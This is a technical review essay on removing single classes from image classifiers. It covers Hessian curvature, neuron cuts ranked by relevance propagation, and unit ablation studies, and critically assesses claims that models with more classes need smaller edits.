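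The first steps of unlearning with random wrong labels follow the gradient of one class's images under those labels. This gradient is close to one of Papyan's class averages, so the steps should run mostly along stiff directions. That may be why a short round of such training can reduce a class's accuracy to zero.

### Random and aligned edits

A made-up example shows how much the direction of an edit matters. Suppose a network has 10 million parameters and s stiff directions, each with eigenvalue λ, and all other directions are perfectly flat. A random step of length r spreads its squared length evenly over all 10 million directions on average, so the expected increase in the loss is

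½ r² × sλ / 10,000,000

A step of the same length along one stiff direction raises the loss by ½ r²λ. The table gives the results for a step of length 0.1.

| Stiff directions | Eigenvalue of each | Random step | Step along one stiff direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.0000005 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.000005 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0000005 | 0.05 |

With ten stiff directions, the aligned edit does a million times as much damage as the random one. Increasing the number of stiff directions to 100 makes the random edit ten times as harmful but doesn't change the damage from the aligned edit. The number of stiff directions is therefore no reason to expect smaller targeted edits in models with more classes. It is also a poor measure of lost redundancy, because 9,999,900 directions are still flat after the increase.

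The last row covers the possibility that stiff directions become less stiff as classes are added. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) finds that, in linear networks trained with squared error, the largest eigenvalue is directly related to the largest class's share of the data. With classes of equal size, that share falls from 10% to 1% between 10 and 100 classes, and in the table, the eigenvalue is assumed to fall in proportion.

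Such a fall could happen even if individual classes were no more robust. In a model with 100 equal classes, each class contributes only 1% of the average loss, so the same damage to one class raises the average a tenth as much as it would in a ten-class model.

### Hessian Surgery

Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, deliberately edited a network along its stiff directions to raise accuracy on weak classes without retraining, rather than to remove a class. They first fine-tuned all of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, which has about 23.6 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Before the edit, the network classified 84.9% of test images correctly, but only 68.6% of cats and 69.0% of dogs.

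The eight largest eigenvalues ranged from 828.6 down to 20.5, while the median eigenvalue in the bulk was 0.0134, about 62,000 times smaller than the largest. The ninth eigenvalue was close to zero in this measurement, but in a repeat with different numbers of images it was between 43 and 56, and the largest varied between 463 and 897. The estimates are noisy because each used at most a few hundred images.

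The method first finds the nine stiffest directions. It then moves the weights a short way forwards and backwards along each one and records how the accuracy of every class changes. An optimiser uses these measurements to choose the combination of steps that should help the weakest classes most, excluding any combination predicted to lower the accuracy of a class above 85% by more than one percentage point. After each edit, the method measures everything again, because the stiff directions have shifted, and it undoes edits that do too much harm.

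Eight edits, none longer than 0.02, raised accuracy on cats by 7.5 points and on dogs by 5.9. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but accuracy on horses fell by 6.5 points, on deer by 3.5, on planes by 3.3 and on ships by 3.1. The one-point limit applied to the predicted loss from each edit, so it did not prevent larger losses over the series.

These side effects occur because each stiff direction represents a contrast between classes. Moving one way along the stiffest direction improved performance on cats, frogs and dogs but harmed it on planes and horses. Other directions helped with cats but harmed performance on dogs, and from one edit to the next, accuracy on one of these two classes rose as accuracy on the other fell. Removing a class by moving along stiff directions would probably have similar side effects, especially if the class has close neighbours.

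Vigna and Bontemps also moved the network's parameters a total distance of about 2 along random directions perpendicular to the stiff ones, at least 12 times as far as the eight edits combined. No class's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. They conclude that the information that distinguishes the classes is concentrated in nine directions. However, the result mainly confirms that random edits are harmless, because a random direction in a space of 23.6 million dimensions has almost no component along any particular nine directions.

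Another of their experiments suggests that well-chosen steps outside the stiff directions can affect individual classes. After the edits, they trained the network further and removed the stiff components from every gradient, but accuracy on cats still fell from 76.1% to 71.0%. They recomputed the stiff directions only once per pass through the data, and they attribute the drop to those directions rotating in between. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that some fairly flat directions affect accuracy on cats.

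On CIFAR-100, the method narrowed the spread in accuracy between classes by only 1.6%. Vigna and Bontemps had enough memory to use only 45 of the expected 99 stiff directions. Accuracy on some classes still changed a lot, rising 14.6 points for willow trees and falling 14.6 points for plates. The largest eigenvalue was 442, just below the 463 to 897 measured with ten classes, so it did not fall tenfold as each class's share of the data did. However, the two networks also differed in accuracy, at 60.3% and 84.9%, so comparing them is a weak test of how stiffness depends on the number of classes.

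### When the estimate misleads

The Hessian describes the average loss, so a direction can look flat and still strongly affect the loss on a few examples. If an edit raises the loss on one of 50,000 training images from 0 to 5, the average rises by only 0.0001. The directions that matter for forgetting a single example may therefore be among the millions of flat ones.

Rare classes have the same problem. Vigna and Bontemps also used ISIC-2019, a set of skin images in eight classes, with vascular lesions making up less than 1% of the data. A random sample of 1,500 images would have contained about two of them, so the researchers drew up to 250 images from each class to measure the effects of each direction. An editor with a particular target similarly needs to measure curvature on that target's data as well as on average.

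The second-order estimate also assumes that training has reached a minimum. Sagun and colleagues found some negative eigenvalues after long training, so the loss still curved downwards in some directions, but these eigenvalues were tiny compared with the outliers. Large language models may be further from a minimum. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found extremely large negative eigenvalues in an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, measured on short passages from Wikipedia. The measurement was rough, and the model's training data are not public. If the result is correct, a step in some directions would lower the loss on that text, and the estimate could not be read simply as an increase in loss.

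Step length is the most serious limit on edits that remove units. Vigna and Bontemps found that even for edits no longer than about 0.05, class accuracies changed only about 57% as much as linearly predicted. Removing units moves a network much further. If a unit has 500 incoming weights with a typical size of 0.05, setting them all to zero is a step of about 1.1, more than 50 times the longest single edit in Hessian Surgery. Removing 100 such units is a step of about 11.

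At that distance, the loss may not follow a quadratic curve. In Doimo and colleagues' networks of clones, training error rose only once too few neurons remained to form a single clone. The curvature at the starting point does not show where that rise begins, so finding how many units an edit must cut requires cutting them.

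## Cutting the neurons behind one class in four image classifiers

Chang and colleagues (2024, revised June 2025) measured how much of a layer they had to cut to remove one class from each of four image classifiers. All four are convolutional networks: an All-CNN trained on MNIST, a VGG-16 trained on mini-ImageNet, and two ResNet-50s, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. Their claim that models with more classes need smaller edits depends mostly on the two ResNets.

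### Ranking neurons by relevance

The method uses no training images. It starts with a few other images of the target class, such as 36 pictures of the digit 1, and scores every neuron by how much it helps the network recognise each one. The scoring technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, takes the network's output for the target class and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among neurons in proportion to their contributions. The relevance of neuron k in layer l is

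R_k(l) = Σ_j [a_k w_kj / Σ_k′ a_k′ w_k′j] × R_j(l+1)

where a_k is the neuron's activity, w_kj is its weight to neuron j in the next layer, and the sum over k′ covers all the neurons in layer l. For example, suppose neuron j has a relevance of 6 and received an input of 2 from one neuron and 1 from another. The first neuron gets 4 of the 6 and the second gets 2. A neuron's relevance is the sum of its shares from all the neurons above it, and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

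The fraction can become very large when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of 3 and −2.9, a relevance of 6 would be split into 180 and −174. The epsilon rule, which Chang and colleagues used for their main results, prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator.

They applied the cuts to one fully connected layer, and recommend the one just before the output layer. The formula is much simpler there because only the target class starts with any relevance, and its score, apart from the bias, is the sum of each neuron's activity times its weight. A neuron's relevance is therefore proportional to its contribution to the target's score, like the contributions of 0.5 and 2 points in the earlier example with 20 and 5 units.

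This ranking doesn't account for the other classes. A neuron that adds 2 points to both the target class and the highest-scoring other class gets a high relevance, although cutting it leaves the gap between them unchanged. Some of the cuts may therefore be unnecessary, and a method that ranked neurons by their effect on this gap might need fewer.

Different images of a class activate somewhat different neurons, so the next step is to find neurons that recur across images. For each image, the method lists the N most relevant neurons in the layer, with N between 50 and 200. It then counts how many lists each neuron appears on and cuts the neurons with the highest counts first.

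Cutting a neuron means setting its incoming weights to zero. The revised paper also describes disconnecting it from the next layer, which matters because a neuron with no input can still pass on a positive bias. The network is not trained further afterwards. The edits took 0.5 to 15 seconds, compared with 71 seconds to 48 minutes for retraining.

### Accuracy as the cut grows

The table gives the results for the epsilon rule, with N set to 50 for MNIST and 150 for the other datasets. Percentages are shares of the edited layer.

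| Dataset | Target accuracy before | Smaller cuts | Cut that nearly removed the target | Other classes, before and after that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.64 at 8%, 0.13 at 12% | 0.005 at 16% | 0.98, 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.67 at 10%, 0.34 at 15%, 0.11 at 20% | 0.03 at 25% | 0.98, 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.07 at 7.5% | 0.01 at 10% | 0.82, 0.81 |
| mini-ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.56 at 4%, 0.18 at 8% | 0.00 at 10% | 0.83, 0.83 |

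In some of the networks, the first few cuts had little effect on target accuracy. Removing 4% of the MNIST layer left it at 0.99, and removing 2% of the mini-ImageNet layer lowered it only from 0.88 to 0.85. This is what one would expect if many neurons contribute to a class's score and that score is well above those of the other classes.

The best evidence for an effect of class count comes from the two ResNet-50 networks. After a 10% cut, the CIFAR-10 network still recognised 67% of the images from its target class, while the CIFAR-100 network recognised 1%. Chang and colleagues enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels for both networks.

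Part of the difference in the cuts needed comes from using a score of zero as the goal. Random guessing would score 0.10 on a class of CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on a class of CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network fell to about chance at a 20% cut and the CIFAR-100 network at 10%, so the ratio is 2 to 1 with chance as the goal, instead of 2.5 to 1. But the difference in chance levels can't account for the gap between 0.67 and 0.01 at equal cuts.

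### The explanation from redundancy

Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. In their account, a model with few classes can spread its knowledge of each class over many neurons, so the remaining neurons compensate for a small cut. With more classes, the model has less redundancy and each parameter matters more to performance. In the 2024 version, they state this as a fact about models with "identical parameter counts", although only the two ResNet-50 networks have nearly identical counts. In the revision, they propose only that models with fewer classes "might develop more redundant representations".

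They infer redundancy from the size of the cut, rather than measuring it separately from the edits, and then use it to explain the size of the cut, so the results cannot be evidence against that explanation. Either of the measurements by Casper and colleagues, tolerance of random ablation or the number of independent patterns of activity, would have been a separate check.

The explanation is still plausible, because the critical sizes that Doimo and colleagues estimated imply that a layer of fixed width would hold about half as many clones for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10. But their estimates came from wide networks with a different design, trained under conditions that favour clones, and the ResNet-50 networks may not have contained any.

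Other differences between the two ResNets could also have produced the result. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and a network trained on fewer examples of a class may depend on fewer features to recognise it. The CIFAR-100 network was also less accurate on the other classes before the edit, at 0.82 compared with 0.98 for the CIFAR-10 network. It had 99 other classes instead of 9, so a smaller fall in the target class's score may have been enough for another class to score higher.

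The MNIST result is hard to explain by class count alone. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, but the cut that nearly removed the target was 16% of the layer for MNIST and 25% for CIFAR-10. That 9-point gap is more than half the 15-point gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Network design, image type and layer width differ between MNIST and CIFAR-10, and together they evidently matter a great deal.

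### Counting neurons instead of percentages

Chang and colleagues cut 80 neurons for MNIST, 400 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 400 for mini-ImageNet. These numbers do not fall steadily as the number of classes grows. The smallest cut was in the MNIST network, which has only ten classes, and the mini-ImageNet network needed as many cuts as the CIFAR-10 network.

The layers had very different widths, and the percentage of neurons cut can depend heavily on the architecture. Eighty neurons are 16% of a layer of 500, while 400 are about 10% of the 4,096 in each hidden fully connected layer of a standard VGG-16. If mini-ImageNet's target had required the same 400 neurons in a layer of 2,048, the cut would have been about 20%, as for CIFAR-10, although the number might not stay at 400 in a narrower layer.

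For the ResNet-50 networks, 400 and 200 neurons are about 20% and 10% of the 2,048. After a 20% cut, the CIFAR-10 network still recognised 11% of the images from its target class. Reducing that to 3% took a 25% cut, or about 510 neurons. Whether the CIFAR-10 figure is taken as 400 or 510, the CIFAR-100 network needed at most half as many cuts, so counts and percentages lead to the same conclusion for this pair.

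Chang and colleagues do not name the layer that contained these neurons. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNet-50, ends the network with 2,048 channels, a step that averages each channel's map into one number, and a single fully connected layer that gives the class scores. The neurons cannot be in that output layer, because it has only 10 or 100 units here. They may have added another fully connected layer or cut some of the 2,048 channels.

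The choice affects how complete the cuts were. ResNet-50 is built from blocks that add their input to their output through a shortcut. Setting the weights into a channel of the last block to zero would remove what that block computes for the channel, but not the value that arrives through the shortcut. A neuron counted as cut would then still partly work, so the edit would need to include more neurons. If both ResNets were cut in the same place, the comparison between them is still fair, but their percentages might not be comparable with those from the other two designs.

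*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced the All-CNN, a network made only of convolutional layers. The paper's three base networks for CIFAR images had no layer wider than 192 channels, and adding fully connected layers at the top made accuracy 0.5 to 1 percentage points worse. The fully connected layer of about 500 neurons in the MNIST network was therefore probably added later, and its width had nothing to do with the number of digits.

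### How many classes mini-ImageNet has

Chang and colleagues describe mini-ImageNet as having 1,000 classes, which is the number in the full ImageNet competition dataset. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), which introduced mini-ImageNet, defines it as 60,000 images in 100 classes. The VGG-16 had been pretrained on ImageNet, and such a network normally has 1,000 outputs, so it may have been classifying images into 1,000 classes even if all the test images came from 100.

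Neither reading gives the claim much support. If the VGG-16 had 100 classes, the same number as the CIFAR-100 network, then needing about the same percentage cut is consistent with the claim but doesn't test it at a third class count. If it had 1,000, it had ten times as many classes as the CIFAR-100 network but needed about the same percentage cut, and twice as many cuts in absolute terms. To defend the claim, one would then have to argue that the VGG-16 was more redundant for some other reason, such as its wider layer.

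### The cost also depends on the search

Chang and colleagues repeated the MNIST edit with several ways of scoring neurons. They used the same network and target class each time, so the network's redundancy could not have changed, but the amount they had to cut varied a lot.

| Scoring method | Target accuracy after a 16% cut | After a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule, N = 50 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
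| Epsilon rule, N = 100 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| PatternNet, N = 50 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| PatternAttribution, N = 50 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

PatternNet and PatternAttribution are other ways to trace an output back to the parts of the network that produced it. With PatternAttribution, the network still recognised 83% of the target's images after a fifth of the layer was cut. A variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately reduced target accuracy to 2% at a 16% cut, nearly as low as with the epsilon rule. A researcher who had tried only the original PatternAttribution might have concluded that the network stored the digit 1 very redundantly.

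The length of the lists matters because every appearance counts equally, whether a neuron is first or fiftieth. When N is 100 in a layer of 500, each list contains a fifth of the layer, and neurons of moderate relevance can appear as often as the most important ones. The method then cuts some of the wrong neurons early. With N at 100, Chang and colleagues needed to cut 20% to 24% of the MNIST layer to get roughly the effect they got by cutting 16% with N at 50.

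On mini-ImageNet, by contrast, longer lists lowered target accuracy more. With lists of 100 neurons, it was still 0.08 after a 12% cut, while lists of 150 or 200 reduced it to zero after a 10% cut. A hundred neurons are about 2% of a 4,096-neuron layer, so the short lists may have missed some important neurons.

Three other versions of layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost the same results as the epsilon rule, with MNIST target accuracy between 0.001 and 0.007 at a 16% cut. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the versions differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions and small denominators. In the layer just before the output, all of them should rank the largest positive contributors to the target's score near the top, in much the same order.

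The search probably does not explain the ResNet result. On CIFAR-10, lists of 150 and 200 neurons gave the same 0.67 at a 10% cut, and so did all four rules. On CIFAR-100, the results at that cut were all 0.01. A better search might still narrow the gap, since none of these versions accounts for a neuron's effect on rival classes. If the neurons that contribute most to a class also support its rivals more often in CIFAR-10 than in CIFAR-100, ranking by contribution would waste more cuts on CIFAR-10.

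### One target per dataset

Chang and colleagues removed only one class from each network, such as the digit 1 from MNIST and class 0 from mini-ImageNet. Comparing the ResNets therefore means comparing one class of CIFAR-10 with one class of CIFAR-100. Some classes are easier to remove than others, and one class per network is too few to estimate how much of the difference is due to the choice of class.

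That variation can be large even for one method. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) lists ten results for an unlearning method called DELETE. Target accuracy fell to 0% or 2% in eight, but only to 26% and 28% in the other two. DELETE works differently from cutting neurons, so cutting neurons may produce a different spread. A fair test of the class-count claim would remove every class in turn, or at least a random sample of classes, and compare the distributions of results.

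A smaller concern is that Chang and colleagues chose the neurons using images from the test sets and do not describe a separate set for measuring accuracy. If they measured accuracy on the same images, the target class could score lower than it would on new images, because the cuts were fitted to those images. This would hardly affect the result for the digit 1 in MNIST, where 36 of the 1,135 test images were used for selection.

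The overlap could matter more for CIFAR-100, which has only 100 test images per class, compared with 1,000 in CIFAR-10. If the researchers again used 36 images, these would be 36% of the target class's test images in CIFAR-100 and 3.6% in CIFAR-10. Even so, a target accuracy of 0.01 would mean that the network recognised at most one of the 64 images not used in the selection, so reusing the other 36 could not have produced the gap between 0.67 and 0.01.

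The CIFAR-10 edit took 14.44 seconds and the CIFAR-100 edit took 0.53 seconds, although the networks had almost the same number of parameters. This may be because the researchers analysed many more images for CIFAR-10.

### Neurons shared between classes

To find out why the classifiers could still recognize the other classes, Chang and colleagues compared the neurons selected for ten different classes. The largest overlap between two classes was 30% to 47% of the cut neurons, and no neuron was selected for all ten. They argue that neurons respond differently to different kinds of image, so cutting the ones most relevant to one class can leave enough neurons to support the other classes.

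The second finding is weak evidence of specialisation. Suppose each class's most relevant neurons were a random 20% of the layer, chosen regardless of what the neurons respond to. The chance of a given neuron belonging to all ten sets would be 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million, so a layer of 2,048 neurons would almost certainly contain no such neuron.

The pairwise overlaps are more informative. Two random sets of 200 neurons from a layer of 2,048 would share about 20, or 10% of each set. Across the 45 pairs of ten classes, the largest overlap by chance would be about 15% for sets of 200 and about 25% for sets of 400. The reported overlaps are higher, so at least some pairs of classes rely on many of the same neurons. These pairs may include similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

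Cutting the neurons for one class could therefore remove nearly half of the most relevant neurons for another. Average accuracy still fell very little, which suggests either that other neurons could support the neighbouring class or that the average hid a drop in that class's accuracy.

The number of classes might also affect this sharing. If each class in a 100-class network had 10% of the layer as its most relevant neurons, an average neuron would belong to ten such sets. In a ten-class network with sets of 20%, it would belong to two. Cutting a neuron would therefore affect more classes in the 100-class network. But removing one class would cut an average of 10% of another class's set, compared with 20% in the ten-class network. So sharing neurons among more classes need not increase the damage to each class if the edit removes a smaller share of the layer.

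### Sensitivity of the target and sensitivity of the rest

The redundancy explanation conflates two kinds of sensitivity, which are how easily a small, well-aimed cut removes the target class and how much the same cut harms the other classes. If each parameter became more critical to the whole model as classes were added, both should increase.

In the ResNets, only the target's sensitivity clearly increased. The cuts that nearly removed the target lowered accuracy on the other classes by about 0.01 in both networks. In the mini-ImageNet network, accuracy on the other classes was unchanged to two decimal places, while in the MNIST network it fell by 0.02. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network's other nine classes began to fall more when the researchers cut beyond 25%. At 30%, it was between 0.93 and 0.97, depending on the scoring rule and list length.

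A simpler possibility is that the CIFAR-100 network concentrated the target class's score in fewer neurons, as in the earlier example with 5 strong contributors instead of 20 weak ones. The network would then be less redundant for that class, but not necessarily more fragile overall.

However, the same fall in average accuracy can hide more damage to a single class when there are more classes. A fall of 0.01 is equivalent to one class losing 9 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 network and 99 points in the CIFAR-100 network, where the average class had less than that to lose. Because of rounding, a reported fall of 0.01 could be anything from just above zero to just under 0.02. Without accuracies for individual classes, readers cannot rule out that the CIFAR-100 network completely lost the ability to recognise a class similar to the removed one.

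Removing a class can also slightly raise accuracy on the others, because the network stops mistaking their images for the removed class. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports this effect from lowering only the target class's output bias. The effect was probably small here. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, each ResNet would have mistaken about 0.2% of the remaining images for the target before the edit. Correcting all of them would hide at most 0.2 percentage points of lost accuracy.

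Chang and colleagues got different results when they added random noise to the relevant neurons instead of cutting them. Accuracy on the other classes fell more for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. With Gaussian noise, it fell from 0.82 to 0.56 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.98 to 0.79 for CIFAR-10. With Laplacian noise, which produces more extreme values, it fell to 0.29 for CIFAR-100 and 0.71 for CIFAR-10.

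Noise did hurt the other classes more in the network with more classes, which fits the idea that 100 classes leave less room for error between them. This comparison is fair only if the noise was equally strong relative to each network's normal activity. Cutting a neuron removes a contribution that mostly helped the target class, whereas noise can also raise the scores of wrong classes, so a network could tolerate cutting but not noise.

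Accuracy may also fail to reveal damage to the features of the remaining classes. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* compared changes in the target's features with changes in those of the other classes, and found that many unlearning methods had weak or near-zero selectivity. In some cases selectivity was negative, meaning the other classes' features changed more than the target's.

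### Whether the class was removed

Near-zero accuracy on the target class is weak evidence that the class has been removed, because lowering its output bias alone can produce the same result, as *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* confirmed. That edit changes only one parameter, far fewer than cutting 80 neurons does, regardless of the network's size or number of classes.

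Chang and colleagues avoided editing the output layer alone for this reason. But cutting neurons in the layer before it may still leave a lot of information about the target class. About 1,850 of 2,048 neurons remain after the CIFAR-100 edit, and the earlier layers are unchanged. The method removes the neurons the output layer relied on most to recognise the class, but others may carry the same information with smaller weights, and a newly trained output layer could use them.

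Later work found such information after other kinds of unlearning. Gao and colleagues found that the methods they tested mainly turned the output weights away from the target's features and left the features largely unchanged. In the ten DELETE results in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, a linear probe recognised between 76% and 98% of the target's images, and a relearning attack restored target accuracy to between 92% and 100%. These methods retrain weights instead of cutting neurons, so a probe of the networks Chang and colleagues edited could give different results.

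Chang and colleagues drew their own evidence for removal from two other tests. One used attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that count for or against the network's prediction. After the MNIST edit, more pixels counted against the prediction, but the network still picked out the main content of the image. For CIFAR-100, the maps changed less than for the other datasets. The researchers attribute this to low redundancy, which meant they had to cut only a few neurons. But a smaller edit should change the maps less, whatever the reason for its size.

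The other test was a membership inference attack, reported as a forgetting rate, which is the share of the target class's images that the attack classifies as never used in training. The rate was 0.99 or 1.00 in all four edited networks. It was also 1.00 for the mini-ImageNet network with Gaussian noise, which still labelled 91% of the target's images correctly and had an accuracy of 0.00 on all other classes combined. That network probably assigned almost every image to the class it was meant to forget.

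## Removing units from a classifier with 365 scene classes

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units from a VGG-16 classifier with 365 scene classes. The network was trained on Places365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, airfields and ski resorts. It labelled 53.3% of new images correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. Bau and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer, which has 512, by setting each unit's output to zero at every position in the image. They did not retrain the network afterwards.

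### How they ranked and scored

Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units separately for each class. For ski resorts, they removed each unit on its own, measured how far accuracy on ski resorts fell, and put the units that caused the largest drops first. They ranked units on training images and tested the removal of whole groups on separate validation images, so they did not choose units based on the images used for scoring.

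Unlike the relevance scores of Chang and colleagues, this ranking accounts for rival classes, so a unit that supports ski resorts and their strongest rival equally ranks low. Its weakness is that when two units are redundant, so that either is enough on its own, both rank near the bottom.

The score for a single class is accuracy on a two-way question: whether or not an image shows a ski resort. Only one validation image in 365 does, so a network that always answered no would be right 99.7% of the time. Bau and colleagues therefore used a balanced test, which gives both kinds of image equal weight:

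balanced accuracy = ½ (share of ski resorts accepted + share of other scenes rejected)

A network that labels every image "not a ski resort" is right on 0% of ski resorts and 100% of other scenes, so it scores 50%. Labeling every image "ski resort" also scores 50%, so chance on this test is 50%.

### Twenty units out of 512

The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

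| Units removed | Ski resorts (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the balanced scores mean that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts before the edit, 28% after losing four units and 7% after losing 20.

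Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every class and found that ski resorts were typical. Removing each class's top 20 units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those 20 units reduced balanced accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

The 0.7-point fall in overall accuracy is an average over 365 equally common classes, so it amounts to about 256 points of single-class accuracy in total. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these points. Other classes must have lost at least 150 between them, perhaps mostly in other snowy or mountainous scenes.

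A rough calculation shows why most classes could still avoid serious damage. With 20 important units per class, the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. But two classes with unrelated sets of 20 would share only 0.8 units on average, so removing the ski resort units would usually remove at most one of an unrelated class's important units.

### Spare for one class, needed for the rest

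The classifier recognised ski resorts almost as well after 492 of the layer's 512 units were removed together, but its accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell to 2.1%. The layer's redundancy therefore depends on the task. About 96% of the units are spare for recognising ski resorts, but far fewer are spare for telling all 365 scenes apart.

Some of the difference arises because the two-way test is easy. Most other scenes look nothing like a ski resort, so a few detectors for snow and mountains can rule out kitchens and corridors. Telling a ski resort from another snowy scene may take more units, but such pairs make up a small part of the score. Removing the least important units could even raise accuracy on a single class.

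Removing a class was easy here and the average side effects were small, because each class relied on a few units and unrelated classes mostly relied on different ones. Redundancy is said to make a class harder to remove but limit the side effects, but these results show that an edit can have limited side effects without the target being stored redundantly. However, Bau and colleagues measured only the network's own answers, so a linear probe might still detect ski resorts from the remaining 492 units.

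### One unit for beds

Two years earlier, an overlapping team had found that removing a single unit could sharply lower accuracy on a class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on Places or ImageNet. One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

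As with the bed unit, removing any one of more than half the units in that layer lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Among 365 classes, some class will always do worse by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units. The worst-hit classes then lost less accuracy, which suggests that the networks concentrated information about classes in individual units.

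The researchers also removed units one at a time, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

### The dispute over selective units

Zhou and colleagues were replying to Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), who argued in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that units tuned to one class are no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's selectivity as

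(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and μ_rest its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then removed units one at a time and recorded how much the loss on all test images rose.

A unit's selectivity barely predicted how much damage removing it caused. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, was 0.095 in a network trained on MNIST. In one trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to cause less damage, though nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. DeepMind, where the researchers worked, told the public that "cat neurons" may be easier to interpret but are not more important (DeepMind, 2018).

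Zhou and colleagues reproduced this result for overall accuracy. But when they measured the damage to the worst-hit class instead, removing more selective units did more harm. Both findings can be true. In a hypothetical network with 100 classes, removing one unit might lower accuracy by 30 points on a single class, while removing another lowers it by 0.3 points on every class. Overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points in both cases, even though the first unit is vital to its class. Overall accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure for shrinking a network, but anyone who wants to remove a class needs the figures for individual classes.

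Averaging hides less of the damage in a network with ten classes, where a 30-point loss in one class lowers the average by 3 points. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that copies of selective units may also have hidden their importance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2018 study that found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed several units together, although removing single units had given results consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues.

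Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about 2 points when it fell almost to zero. A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, gained more than 2 points with the penalty. Networks therefore do not have to learn selective units to classify well, although Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary networks learn them and depend on them. A network trained to avoid selectivity would probably need larger edits, because each class would be spread over more units.

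Common training methods already have some of this effect. Zhou and colleagues retrained their Places AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, silencing a random half of its units at each training step. Afterward, no single unit in that layer mattered nearly as much to any class, and overall accuracy fell by 2 points. However, units in the previous layer became more important to individual classes, so the concentration had partly moved there.

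### Class-specific cuts in newer vision models

Later experiments mostly support the view that a few well-chosen units matter far more to a class than random ones. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) studied an AlexNet that had learned its features without class labels. Silencing its face-selective units lowered top-five accuracy (how often the right class was among the network's top five answers) by an average of 53.2 points on the ten worst-hit ImageNet classes. Silencing scene-selective units did not lower accuracy on those ten classes, and silencing random groups of equal size produced no such pattern.

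Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that, in such models, removing the units its method selected caused a loss of 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units caused a loss of 0.81 points.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, made much smaller cuts. For each image, they zeroed one neuron in each of 12 layers, or 12 of 36,864 neurons. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points in a standard model and by 26.5 points in one that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Both models had almost the same structure and finished training on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes.

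Wang and colleagues also kept only the five most important neurons per layer for a class and zeroed the other 3,067. In one comparison, the model still recognised 54.1% of the class's images. Keeping the five most active neurons instead gave 53.2%, so the elaborate search for important neurons added little. The cuts left the attention parts of the model intact, which may have carried much of the information.

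Tests that keep only part of a network can be misleading if they use only images of the target class. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reduced a ResNet-101 to about 34% of its channels for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on the chosen class rose from 78% to 95%, but a network that gave every image that label would score 100%. If, hypothetically, the reduced network also gave the label to 30% of other images, it would score 82.5% on a test with equal numbers of target and other images. The full network would score 89% on the same test if it never gave the label to other images.

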